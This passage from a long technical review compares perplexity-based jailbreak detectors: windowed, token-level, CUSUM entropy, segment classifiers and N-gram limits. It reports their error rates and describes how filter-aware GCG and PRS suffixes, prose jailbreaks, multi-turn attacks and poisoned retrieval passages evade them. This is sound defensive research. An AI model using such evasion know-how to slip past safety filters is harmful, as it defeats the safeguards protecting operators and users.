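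Several later detectors avoid this problem by scoring parts of the prompt.

### Fixed windows

A windowed filter splits the prompt into consecutive blocks of *w* tokens, averages the loss within each block and flags the prompt if any average exceeds a threshold *T*:

$$\max_j \; \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i \in \text{window } j} -\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) > T$$

With ten-token windows, the last two windows in the example lie entirely inside the suffix and have a mean loss of 9, no matter how much harmless text comes before it.

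Window length is a compromise, because a long window mixes the suffix with the request before it, while a single rare name can push a very short window over the threshold. Scoring by window also gives a long harmless prompt more chances to fail. If each harmless window had a 0.2% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a 500-token prompt with 50 windows would fail almost 10% of the time.

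*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* compares a plain perplexity filter, which scores the whole prompt, with a windowed one, which scores ten tokens at a time. Each of five chat models computed the perplexity of its own input. The researchers set the plain filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any harmful request in the AdvBench collection, and the windowed filter's at the highest perplexity of any window in those requests. Neither filter could therefore flag an AdvBench request that had no suffix. Both filters caught practically all GCG prompts.

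The researchers measured false positives by running both filters on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a test set for chat models. The table shows the share each filter rejected.

| Chat model | Plain filter (%) | Windowed filter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1 | 14.8 |
| Falcon | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Guanaco | 5.7 | 16.2 |
| ChatGLM | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| MPT | 7.6 | 7.1 |
| Average | 6.3 | 8.9 |

The windowed filter rejected fewer instructions than the plain one on two models, which is possible because each filter has its own threshold. Both thresholds are fairly low because they come from AdvBench's well-formed requests. A defender could probably raise them to reject fewer harmless prompts without missing many ordinary GCG attacks.

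Higher thresholds would be riskier against an attacker who knows about the filter and tries to keep the suffix's perplexity low. In the main test of such attacks, almost all passed the plain filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. The attacks had also lost most of their effectiveness, as the chat models complied about as often as they did with harmful requests that had no suffix.

A further test used filter-aware suffixes of three lengths. Between 17% and 32% passed the ten-token windowed filter, and average success rates ranged from 32% to 52%. How much the suffixes contributed to that success is unclear, because the averages combine models that comply at very different rates without a suffix. In the paper's other tests, Vicuna complied with about 5% of harmful requests without one, Guanaco with 31% and Falcon with 78%.

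Alon and Kamfonas cite these experiments as showing that the windowed filter blocked 80% of filter-aware attacks, with a false positive rate of roughly 7%. The 80% figure matches the main test, but the windowed filter rejected 8.9% of ordinary instructions. The 7% figure lies between the averages for the two filters.

*Baseline Defenses* calls refusing about one harmless prompt in ten untenable and suggests applying other defences to flagged prompts instead. One defence it tests has ChatGPT paraphrase the prompt before the chat model reads it. On Vicuna, this cut the success rate of GCG attacks from 79% to 5%, the same rate as without the attack suffix. But paraphrasing every prompt made the models' answers to harmless instructions about 10% worse on AlpacaEval. If a service paraphrased only flagged prompts, most users with harmless prompts would avoid that loss.

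### Labelling each token

A windowed filter can show roughly where the strange text is, but its boundaries fall at fixed positions. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, instead label every token as ordinary or adversarial. (This is a different Hu from the one who led the study of sentence probability and grammaticality.)

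Their detector compares two explanations for each token $x_i$. If the token is ordinary, its probability is $p_{0,i}$, which a language model computes from the context. If it belongs to an adversarial string, the detector treats it as a random draw from all $N$ printable tokens, so its probability is $p_{1,i} = 1/N$. A GCG search does not really pick tokens at random, but its output looks random enough for the approximation to be useful.

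Choosing the better explanation for each token separately would mark rare words in normal text and leave gaps in suffixes. The detector therefore adds a penalty each time the label changes between neighbouring tokens. With $c_i = 1$ for an adversarial token and $c_i = 0$ for an ordinary one, it finds the labels that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\big[(1-c_i)\log p_{0,i} + c_i \log p_{1,i}\big] + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}|c_{i+1}-c_i| + \mu\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

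The first sum measures how poorly the labels fit the tokens. The second adds *λ* each time the label changes. The third adds *μ* for every token marked adversarial, so a negative *μ* makes the detector more likely to mark tokens. The default settings are *λ* = 20 and *μ* = −1.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 20,000 printable tokens. A random draw then has a loss of 9.9 nats. With *μ* = −1, marking a token improves the total whenever the language model's loss for that token exceeds 8.9 nats.

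- A rare word in the middle of a normal sentence has a loss of 14. Marking it would gain 5.1 but require two label changes at a cost of 40, so the detector leaves it unmarked.
- A 20-token suffix at the end of the prompt has a mean loss of 11. Marking all of it gains 42 and requires one label change at a cost of 20, so the detector marks it.
- One token inside that suffix is a common word with a loss of 4. Unmarking it would gain 4.9 but cost 40, so it stays marked.

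At its extremes, the penalty reduces this method to the simpler scores. If *λ* is zero, the detector classifies each token independently. If *λ* is extremely large, all tokens must have the same label, which depends on the average loss of the whole prompt.

Under the same assumptions, the token-level detector would miss the 25-token suffix from the start of this section, even though a ten-token window would give it a perplexity of 8,100. With a mean loss of 9, the suffix is slightly too predictable to be classed as random tokens. Marking it would improve the objective by only 2.5 in total, far less than the 20 needed for a label change. Different settings could catch it but might also mark more ordinary text.

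Hu and colleagues present a second version, a chain model that uses the same two distributions and penalties but returns probabilities. It treats each label as unknown and more likely than not to match its neighbours. It computes the probability that each token is adversarial and the probability that the prompt contains any adversarial token. In one of their examples, the estimated probability that a prompt contains no adversarial text falls from 0.99997 to about 10⁻²⁷ when a GCG suffix follows the request. Such extreme numbers depend on the model's assumptions, including that attack tokens are uniformly random, so a defender shouldn't read them as real odds.

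Both versions run in time proportional to the length of the prompt. The first token's loss is usually high because nothing precedes it. The detector therefore gives it the same probability under both explanations, so only its neighbour affects its label.

Hu and colleagues generated 107 GCG suffixes and tested the detector on harmful requests with and without them. They used the smallest GPT-2 model, which needs less than 1 GB of memory and runs on an ordinary processor. Both versions of the detector flagged every prompt with a suffix and none of the 107 without one.

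The marked spans were slightly less accurate. The last column of the table shows the overlap between the marked and true suffixes, which is the number of tokens in both divided by the number in at least one.

| Version, default settings | Share of marked tokens in the suffix (%) | Share of suffix tokens marked (%) | Overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 89.2 | 98.4 | 87.9 |
| Chain model | 90.0 | 98.4 | 88.6 |

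The researchers tuned *λ* and *μ* to maximize overlap and reached 95% with the same GPT-2 model and more than 99% with Llama 2. They do not mention tuning on separate prompts, so these figures may be somewhat too high. The default settings were already good enough for an administrator to see where a suffix starts.

The perfect score on whole prompts is weaker evidence than it looks. The prompts without a suffix were all plain English requests, with none of the code, foreign words or one-word replies that tend to trigger false alarms in perplexity filters. Even for plain English requests, the true false-alarm rate could be almost 3%, given zero false alarms in 107 prompts. Every attack in the test also came from one program, which produces the type of string the detector was designed to catch.

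### Adding up small rises in uncertainty

A suffix that reads fairly well may contain no token surprising enough for either of these methods. Alshaalan and Rodrigues look instead for a small change that persists over many tokens. Their detector uses entropy, which measures how uncertain the language model is about the next token before seeing it:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x_{<t})$$

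Entropy is a sum over every token *v* in the vocabulary, while loss depends on the token that actually comes next. After "The capital of France is", a model is nearly certain of the next word, so entropy is low. If the next word is "banana", the loss is very high.

The detector first needs to know what entropy is normal. It measures this on the system prompt, the fixed instructions that a service places before each user's message. It takes the median entropy there, $\hat\mu_0$, and estimates the usual spread, $\hat\sigma_0$, as 1.4826 times the median distance from that median. (For values on a bell curve, this factor makes the result match the standard deviation.) Medians prevent a few extreme tokens from distorting the baseline. The entropy at each position in the user's message then becomes a standardised score:

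$$Z_t = \frac{H_t - \hat\mu_0}{\hat\sigma_0}$$

The detector adds these scores with a cumulative-sum rule known as CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954:

$$W_t = \max\{0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t - k\}, \qquad W_0 = 0$$

It raises an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold *h*. The constant *k* is an allowance subtracted at every step, and it is zero in the main tests. Because the total can't fall below zero, a long stretch of low entropy at the start of a prompt doesn't offset a later rise.

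With a threshold of 10, a single spike of 4 followed by scores of −0.8 raises no alarm, because the running total returns to zero over the next five tokens. A suffix whose tokens each score only 0.6 raises an alarm after 17 tokens, when the total reaches 10.2. The detector estimates that the suffix began just after the total was last zero.

This rule could wrongly flag long harmless prompts. With *k* at zero, only low scores reduce the total, so random fluctuations can accumulate. If the scores were independent and averaged zero, the total would tend to grow with the square root of the prompt's length. It would rise faster for a harmless message in a style less predictable than the system prompt. Raising *k* to 0.5 should limit this growth, but it lowered the detector's overall performance on all six models tested.

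### Results on fluent suffixes

Alshaalan and Rodrigues ran their main test on the set described earlier, in which the harmless prompts match the more fluent attacks in perplexity. It contains 1,012 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts. Some of the attacks were made with GCG, and the rest came from AutoDAN, AdvPrompter, BEAST and AutoDAN-HGA, which mostly produce more readable text than GCG. Half the harmless prompts were questions from a multilingual collection, and half were from a set of instructions.

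The researchers compared detectors by F1, which, unlike F2, weights precision and recall equally. Whole-prompt perplexity scored 0.67, the same as flagging every prompt in this balanced test. For each model, the table compares the sequential detector with the windowed filter that had the best F1 among five window lengths between 1 and 20 tokens.

| Model | Windowed F1 | Sequential F1 | Windowed AUC | Sequential AUC |
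|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The sequential detector had a clear advantage on the two Llama models. On Vicuna 13B and Qwen2.5 7B, its lead in F1 was smaller than the variation between data splits, and on Vicuna 7B the two methods tied.

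The gain came from the cumulative sum rather than from entropy. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues applied the same cumulative sum to ordinary token loss on Llama 2 7B, F1 rose from 0.82 to 0.87. Using only the single highest value gave an F1 of 0.73 with loss and 0.70 with entropy. They kept entropy because it lets them set a baseline from the system prompt, but a defender who already computes perplexity could probably get most of the benefit by applying the cumulative sum to token losses.

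The detector also locates suffixes well. On Llama 2 7B, 79.6% of the prompts that raised an alarm were attacks in which it fired only inside the suffix. The other 20.4% were harmless prompts, so it never fired on the request before a suffix. The share of alarms that fell only inside a suffix was lower for the windowed filters, at 17% to 46%, partly because a window often also covered the end of the request.

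These shares and the F1 scores imply that the sequential detector caught about 84% of attacks and flagged about 22% of harmless prompts. The best windowed filter caught about 83% and flagged about 42%. Both false positive rates are far too high for refusing prompts automatically, but the harmless prompts were chosen to resemble attacks in perplexity. Ordinary traffic should contain fewer such prompts.

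A separate test was harder still for perplexity filters because its harmless prompts had about three times the perplexity of the fluent attacks. At its best threshold, the windowed filter flagged 99% of the harmless prompts, while the sequential detector flagged 18% and still caught 84% of attacks. The difference may arise because a foreign-language question can be surprising throughout without becoming steadily more uncertain than the baseline.

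The advantage disappeared when the researchers set the thresholds without using the type of attack they were testing. Across all five attack types, the sequential detector's F1 averaged 0.47 and the best windowed filter's 0.48. Both scores are low partly because each test had many more harmless prompts than attacks. The sequential detector regained a small lead when *k* was −0.5, a setting outside the standard form of the rule. The gains in the table may therefore not hold against a new attack.

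### Using a detector to decide when to run a larger check

Because a sequential detector makes many mistakes, Alshaalan and Rodrigues also tried it as a first stage before LLaMA Guard, a language model from Meta that judges whether a prompt is unsafe. LLaMA Guard took about half a second per prompt on a data-centre graphics processor. With the detector in front, LLaMA Guard reads only the prompts the detector flags, and the rest go straight to the chat model.

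The test stream contained 17,297 prompts, of which 724 were attacks. The sequential detector avoided 42% of the calls to the first version of LLaMA Guard, compared with 18% for the best windowed filter. Whole-prompt perplexity avoided only eight calls. The sequential detector raised the share of alarms that were real attacks from 77% to 81%, but lowered the share of attacks caught from 85% to 82%. With the second version of LLaMA Guard, it avoided 34% of calls.

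False alarms matter little in this arrangement, but a missed attack is more serious than it would be if LLaMA Guard checked everything, because no second check follows.

### Classifying and deleting segments

*Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (Khachaturov and Mullins, 2025) describes a filter that doesn't use perplexity. A model that doesn't rely on punctuation splits the prompt into sentence-like segments, and a BERT classifier labels each segment as harmless or part of a suffix. The program relabels a lone flagged segment as harmless if it sits between two harmless ones, because the researchers found that such flags were almost always mistakes. It then deletes the segments that are still flagged and passes the rest to the chat model, or it can issue a warning instead.

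The researchers trained the classifier on harmless instructions joined to suffixes from a collection of about 419,000. Some suffixes came from GCG and others from AmpleGCG, a family of language models trained to write similar ones. On new examples of the same kind, the classifier had an F1 of 98.4% for individual segments.

They then generated up to 20 suffixes for each harmful request and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked.

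| Chat model and suffix generator | Success without the filter (%) | Success with the filter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, AmpleGCG | 81.1 | 1.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, AmpleGCG-plus | 93.1 | 4.0 |
| GPT-3.5, AmpleGCG | 92.1 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4, AmpleGCG-plus | 18.4 | 3.9 |

According to the paper's abstract, the filter reduces attack success to below 4%, but the result for GPT-3.5 is four times that. The filter completely removed 76.4% of suffixes. In one case, it left two ordinary-looking words, and GPT-3.5 still complied. In 2.9% of cases, it deleted the whole prompt.

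Khachaturov and Mullins also tested 50 requests with two techniques designed to get past perplexity filters. Their filter cut the success rates on GPT-3.5 from 80% to 18% and from 78% to 16%. This is the clearest advantage their results show for a trained classifier, which can recognise typical suffix text even when the prompt's average perplexity looks normal. But they had trained the classifier on output from the same family of suffix generators, and they did not test it on the more readable attacks that Alshaalan and Rodrigues used.

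Khachaturov and Mullins ran standard tests of reasoning and knowledge with and without the filter to measure how much it harmed ordinary use. Most scores changed by 1.5% or less in either direction, but scores on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, two tests of common-sense reasoning, fell by 3.0% to 5.1%. They call the overall effect minimal, but both models tested on these two benchmarks lost accuracy on each, so the drops are unlikely to be due to chance. They probably occurred because the filter deleted parts of some questions.

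### Cost, access and errors

| Method | Models it runs | False positives in its tests | What it locates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-prompt perplexity | The chat model or a small scoring model | 6.3% of AlpacaEval instructions | Nothing |
| Windowed perplexity | The same | 8.9% of AlpacaEval instructions; about 42% of perplexity-matched prompts | A block of tokens |
| Token labels | A small scoring model | None among 107 plain requests | The marked tokens |
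| Sequential entropy | The chat model | About 22% of perplexity-matched prompts | An estimated starting point |
| Segment classifier | A segmenter and a BERT classifier | Not counted; accuracy changed by between +0.8% and −5.1% | Whole segments |

The false positive rates come from different prompts, so they cannot be used to rank the five methods. Only the two rates for perplexity-matched prompts, 42% and 22%, can be compared directly.

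Methods that use the chat model's own probabilities can add almost no computation. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* notes that a perplexity filter may need no extra computation, because the model already computes these probabilities while processing its input. The sequential detector adds only a few arithmetic operations per token, but it needs the full distribution over possible next tokens, which a company renting access to someone else's chat model may not be able to see.

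Hu and colleagues avoid that problem by scoring prompts with a separate GPT-2 model, and the segment classifier needs only the text. The classifier's two models have 387 million parameters in total and need about 1.7 GB of graphics memory, which is small compared with a chat model but more than the token-level detector requires. The classifier also needs a large collection of known suffixes for training.

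A service that locates a suffix can remove the suspicious part and pass the rest to the chat model, which will usually refuse a harmful request if it is well trained. But removal also makes false alarms harder for users to notice. If the filter silently removes a sentence from a harmless prompt, the user may get a wrong answer without knowing why, whereas a user who is refused can rephrase the prompt.

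## Jailbreaks that read as ordinary text

Every perplexity defence assumes that attacks are harder for a language model to predict than almost all harmless text. A threshold can block most attacks and allow most ordinary prompts only if this is true. Windowed and sequential detectors score parts of a prompt, but they also depend on some part of the attack being statistically unusual.

A jailbreak written in normal prose can evade a fluency filter even if its writer wasn't trying to. A typical one asks the model to play a character who answers every question, or presents the harmful request as part of a story. The sentences are ordinary English, so their perplexity is in the normal range, which is why Alon and Kamfonas's classifier missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in its test set.

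Optimised attacks can also keep perplexity low. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) found that a perplexity defence always stopped three chat models from writing a forbidden word when the attacker used ordinary GCG suffixes. When the attacker knew about the filter, the defence worked at most 24.2% of the time. Such attacks take computing power and some expertise, whereas anyone can copy a prose jailbreak from a website.

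### An audit in which the detector raised no alarm

*Breaking the Assumptions*, a 2026 audit of six defences, tests prose jailbreaks on six open-weight chat models. The auditors gathered 100 prompts, some their own and the rest from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord. They ran each prompt on each model at five detector thresholds, which produced 3,000 records. The perplexity detector flagged none of these, including the 346 in which the chat model complied with the harmful request.

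The 3,000 records provide less evidence than their number suggests. A prompt's perplexity does not depend on the threshold or the chat model's reply, so if one scoring model rated all the prompts, the records are equivalent to 100 tests with no alarms. The true detection rate could still be as high as about 3%. The 346 successes also count some prompts more than once on the same model, and they average about 69 per threshold. The published rates imply that 260 of them came from one model, IBM's Granite 4.1.

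The result also follows partly from how the auditors defined their subject. They call a jailbreak "semantic" if its perplexity is in the range of ordinary text and if no short passage carries the attack. A perplexity detector should miss prompts that fit this description. The audit's contribution is to show that such prompts circulate publicly and still work on some recent models. (A separate rule based on token ratios filtered out 803 records, which the audit does not count as perplexity detections.)

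The audit calls this a deployment failure, not a design failure. Alon and Kamfonas built their detector to catch strings with unusual statistics and said that it misses human-written jailbreaks. It still does that job, and the mistake is relying on it against a different kind of attack. This distinction is fair to the designers, and it gives buyers a reason to ask which attacks a defence was built to catch before they install it. It is less helpful to someone already running the filter, because attackers choose which kind of jailbreak to send.

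*Breaking the Assumptions* also claims that the prose jailbreaks had lower perplexity than the average harmless prompt, so that no threshold could catch them without rejecting most harmless prompts too. It gives no perplexity figures for harmless prompts, so readers cannot check this.

*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) measures such a reversal in a different attack, in which someone plants misleading passages among the documents that a question-answering system searches. On one collection, the planted passages had a mean perplexity of 11.4, compared with 20.1 for the genuine ones. The AUC was 0.197 because the planted passages usually scored lower. On another collection, the AUC was 0.548, little better than guessing.

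Llama 2 7B computed the perplexities and was also one of the language models that wrote the planted passages. Models tend to assign low perplexity to their own output, so the reversal might have been smaller with another scoring model. A filter could instead reject passages with unusually *low* perplexity, but it would also remove many of the clearest genuine ones.

### A yardstick made from word-pair counts

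Researchers can also use a perplexity limit to compare attacks. Published success rates for jailbreaks are hard to compare because the attacks differ greatly in readability and in how much computation they use. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single perplexity limit that every attack has to meet.

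Their limit uses an N-gram model, which predicts each token from counts of short token sequences. They counted pairs in about one trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit posts and program code. If $C$ is the number of times a token or pair occurs in that text, the probability of a token given the one before it is

$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1}, w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})}$$

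They add 1 to the count of every pair so that pairs missing from the text do not get a probability of zero. The filter then moves an eight-token window along the prompt, computes the perplexity of the seven pairs inside it, and rejects the prompt if any window reaches the cut-off of 38,276.

Boreiko and colleagues chose that number because it admitted 99.9% of windows from real text that they had left out of the counts. It also admitted 99.9% of prompts in a separate collection of ordinary instructions.

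The cut-off is very lenient. The tokeniser has 32,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token equal probability would have a perplexity of 32,000, which is below the limit. A window of seven pairs can pass even if four of them never occurred in the training text. If each unseen pair has a probability of one in a million and each of the other three has a probability of 1 in 100, the window's perplexity is about 19,000, and it passes. With five unseen pairs and two common ones, the perplexity is about 72,000, and the window fails.

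Boreiko and colleagues give several reasons for preferring counts to a neural language model:

- The measure is the same for every chat model, whereas perplexity computed by the model under attack changes from one target to the next.
- Anyone can see which pairs raised the score and what kind of text they come from. On Llama 2 7B, for example, successful GCG attacks that met the limit used pairs typical of Reddit unusually often.
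- Looking up a count is fast and needs no graphics processor.
- A neural network can itself be fooled by text designed to mislead it.

The last reason is the weakest, because attackers can also design text to satisfy a table of counts, as the results below show.

The filter got worse when Boreiko and colleagues tried longer sequences of three to six tokens, even though these take in more context. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion different pairs and about 33 trillion different triples. One trillion tokens of text can contain at most a trillion triples, so at least 97% of the possible ones never occur in it. Most of these are nonsense, but some will appear in ordinary new sentences. As more harmless text contains unseen sequences, the cut-off has to rise to keep admitting 99.9% of it, which also lets more attacks through.

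### How the limit changes attack success

Boreiko and colleagues ran five attacks with 300 harmful requests on ten chat models. They measured success without the limit, with the limit applied to the finished attacks, and with versions of the attacks designed to satisfy it. The table gives averages over the ten models.

| Attack | No limit (%) | Finished attacks filtered (%) | Attacks made to satisfy the limit (%) |
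|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89 | 0 | 82 |
| GCG | 28 | 1 | 24 |
| AutoDAN | 22 | 16 | 19 |
| PAIR | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| BEAST | 10 | 9 | 10 |

(PRS finds its suffixes by random search, and PAIR has one language model rewrite requests for another. The paper prints 9% for filtered GCG attacks, but that is the sum of the ten models' rates. Their mean is 0.9%.)

The filter stopped nearly all unreadable attacks that were not designed to pass it, but hardly any of PAIR's readable ones. When PRS and GCG were adapted to pass the filter, they recovered most of their success and still outperformed attacks designed to be readable. Having to pass the filter lowered PRS's success rate from 82% to 63% on Llama 2 7B, but only from 97% to 96% on the newer Llama 3.1 8B.

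The optimised attacks still did not resemble normal prose when they succeeded. For PRS on Llama 2 7B, the median perplexity of eight-token windows, computed with Llama 2 itself, fell from about 784,000 to about 56,000, but text with a perplexity of 56,000 is still gibberish to a reader. The 82% is therefore partly due to a cut-off chosen to reject almost no real text.

Tightening the cut-off to admit only 95% of real text made PRS much less effective. In a test with 50 requests on Llama 2 7B, it succeeded at most about a quarter of the time. But such a filter also rejects one harmless window in 20, and it could reject a much larger share of long prompts.

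### Perplexity tests in developers' products

NVIDIA's open library NeMo Guardrails, which developers use to add checks around a chat model, includes two perplexity filters meant for real use. Both compute perplexity with a large version of GPT-2. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* describes them in unusual detail, including their default thresholds and error rates.

The simpler test computes the perplexity of the beginning and the end of any prompt longer than 20 words, and flags the prompt if either exceeds about 1,846. It caught 49 of 50 GCG prompts, with a false positive rate of 0.04%. But NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest score among those same 50 prompts, which guaranteed that exactly one would fall below it, so the detection rate is not an independent result. The false positive rate is more informative, though it was measured on harmless texts from a few mainly English collections.

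The other test divides the length of the prompt by its perplexity and flags scores above 89.79. It therefore picks out long, unsurprising prompts, contrary to the usual assumption that adversarial text has high perplexity. This makes some sense for human-written jailbreaks, which often need a long set-up. Those in *Breaking the Assumptions* averaged almost 400 tokens, compared with about 30 for the ordinary instructions that Boreiko and colleagues used.

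Length is a weak clue, though. The test caught 31.19% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 7.44% of other prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 were a jailbreak, it would raise about 2,400 false alarms for every jailbreak it caught. NVIDIA inspected the false alarms and found some mislabelled examples and many texts resembling system prompts, so the false-alarm rate may be lower on a service that only answers short questions.

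If the library cannot reach the detector, it lets the request through and returns no error. A company that doesn't monitor the detector separately could therefore lose this protection without noticing. The library also supports NVIDIA's *NemoGuard JailbreakDetect*, a trained classifier that is ready for commercial use according to its documentation.

Google DeepMind tested a perplexity filter as one of several defences to protect Gemini from instructions hidden in material such as emails. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* warns that small changes to an attack can defeat many defences that do well against a fixed set of attacks. Deployed versions of Gemini have further safeguards, but the paper does not say whether these include a perplexity filter.

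NVIDIA's documentation shows that companies can use perplexity tests, but not how many do. Neither developer's account shows that a public chat service screens its users' prompts this way.

### The case for keeping the filter

*SoK* (2025) proposes a common way of evaluating jailbreak filters, based on the share of attacks that pass, the computing overhead and the share of harmless requests refused. A perplexity filter does best on overhead. In NVIDIA's tests, a check took an average of 115 milliseconds with a graphics processor and the recommended kind of separate server, but about two seconds without the processor. Checks based on word-pair counts are even faster.

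The filter also leaves attackers with fewer usable attacks. Published GCG and PRS suffixes almost always fail the word-pair limit, as the middle column of the table shows. An expert could produce a suffix that passes, but many attackers probably copy their jailbreaks, so this matters little for them.

Expert attackers need more computation when a filter is in place. Boreiko and colleagues measured how much computation PRS needed against Llama 2 7B, using 50 requests and filters that each admitted 99.9% of ordinary prompts.

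| Filter | Attack success (%) | Median computation, relative to no filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 1 |
| Word-pair counts | 62 | 1.5 |
| Perplexity from Llama 2, by window | 62 | 6.8 |

Boreiko and colleagues treat the extra computation shown in the last row as a drawback of neural perplexity. They argue that it creates a false sense of security, because a results table does not distinguish an attack that ran out of computing power from one that cannot work. This is a good objection to using neural perplexity in a benchmark. A company defending a service may still be glad to make each attack take almost seven times as much computation, as long as it does not assume that this makes the service safe.

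A chat model's own training can stop some jailbreaks that a perplexity filter misses. Four of the six models in *Breaking the Assumptions* refused all 100 prose jailbreaks with no defence installed. A filter in front of such a model would catch unreadable suffixes and leave the model to refuse the prose.

That division of labour has limits. When the same audit spread a harmful goal over four messages, the four models that had previously refused everything complied in 5.0% to 75.7% of cases. The auditors used a different monitor for these conversations, but a perplexity filter would have had little to detect, because each message was polite, ordinary English.

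### The case against

False alarms are much more common for people who do not write in English. Boreiko and colleagues translated their 300 requests, without any jailbreak suffix, into 12 languages. The word-pair filter rejected one of the English originals, but 68.7% of the Finnish versions, 60.3% of the Hungarian, 37.7% of the French and 29.0% of the German. The requests were harmful, but the filter uses only token pairs, so it should reject harmless sentences in these languages at similar rates.

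The paper calls the rates relatively low for most of the grammatically simpler languages, which it says include French and German. But a service that rejected three in ten German prompts would be of little use to German speakers.

The filter rejected at most 1% of the Russian, Japanese, Korean and Chinese versions. This may have more to do with the tokeniser than with any knowledge of those languages. A tokeniser built mainly for English tends to break other scripts into very small pieces, and pairs of these pieces recur often enough to look normal. In that case, the filter might also accept nonsense written in the same scripts.

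NVIDIA warns that both of its tests produce significantly more false alarms on text in other languages and on program code. A company could switch the filter off for such text, but attackers could then use the exemption.

No perplexity threshold can reliably separate a plainly worded request for help with a crime from a harmless question, because perplexity does not measure what the user is requesting.

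Content filters are classifiers trained to recognise harmful requests or answers by their meaning. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) finds that they can detect many of the jailbreaks that succeed against a chat model on its own, with minimal extra delay or cost. If that holds for a given service, a perplexity filter is worth adding only to catch attacks that the content filter misses.

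Content filters also raise false alarms. In the same evaluation, they sometimes flagged historical or medical questions because of terms such as "bomb", "Nazi party" or "commit suicide". Such questions should not trigger a perplexity filter, but it may reject a recipe in Finnish. A service that refuses any prompt flagged by either filter would therefore turn away users with both kinds of harmless request.
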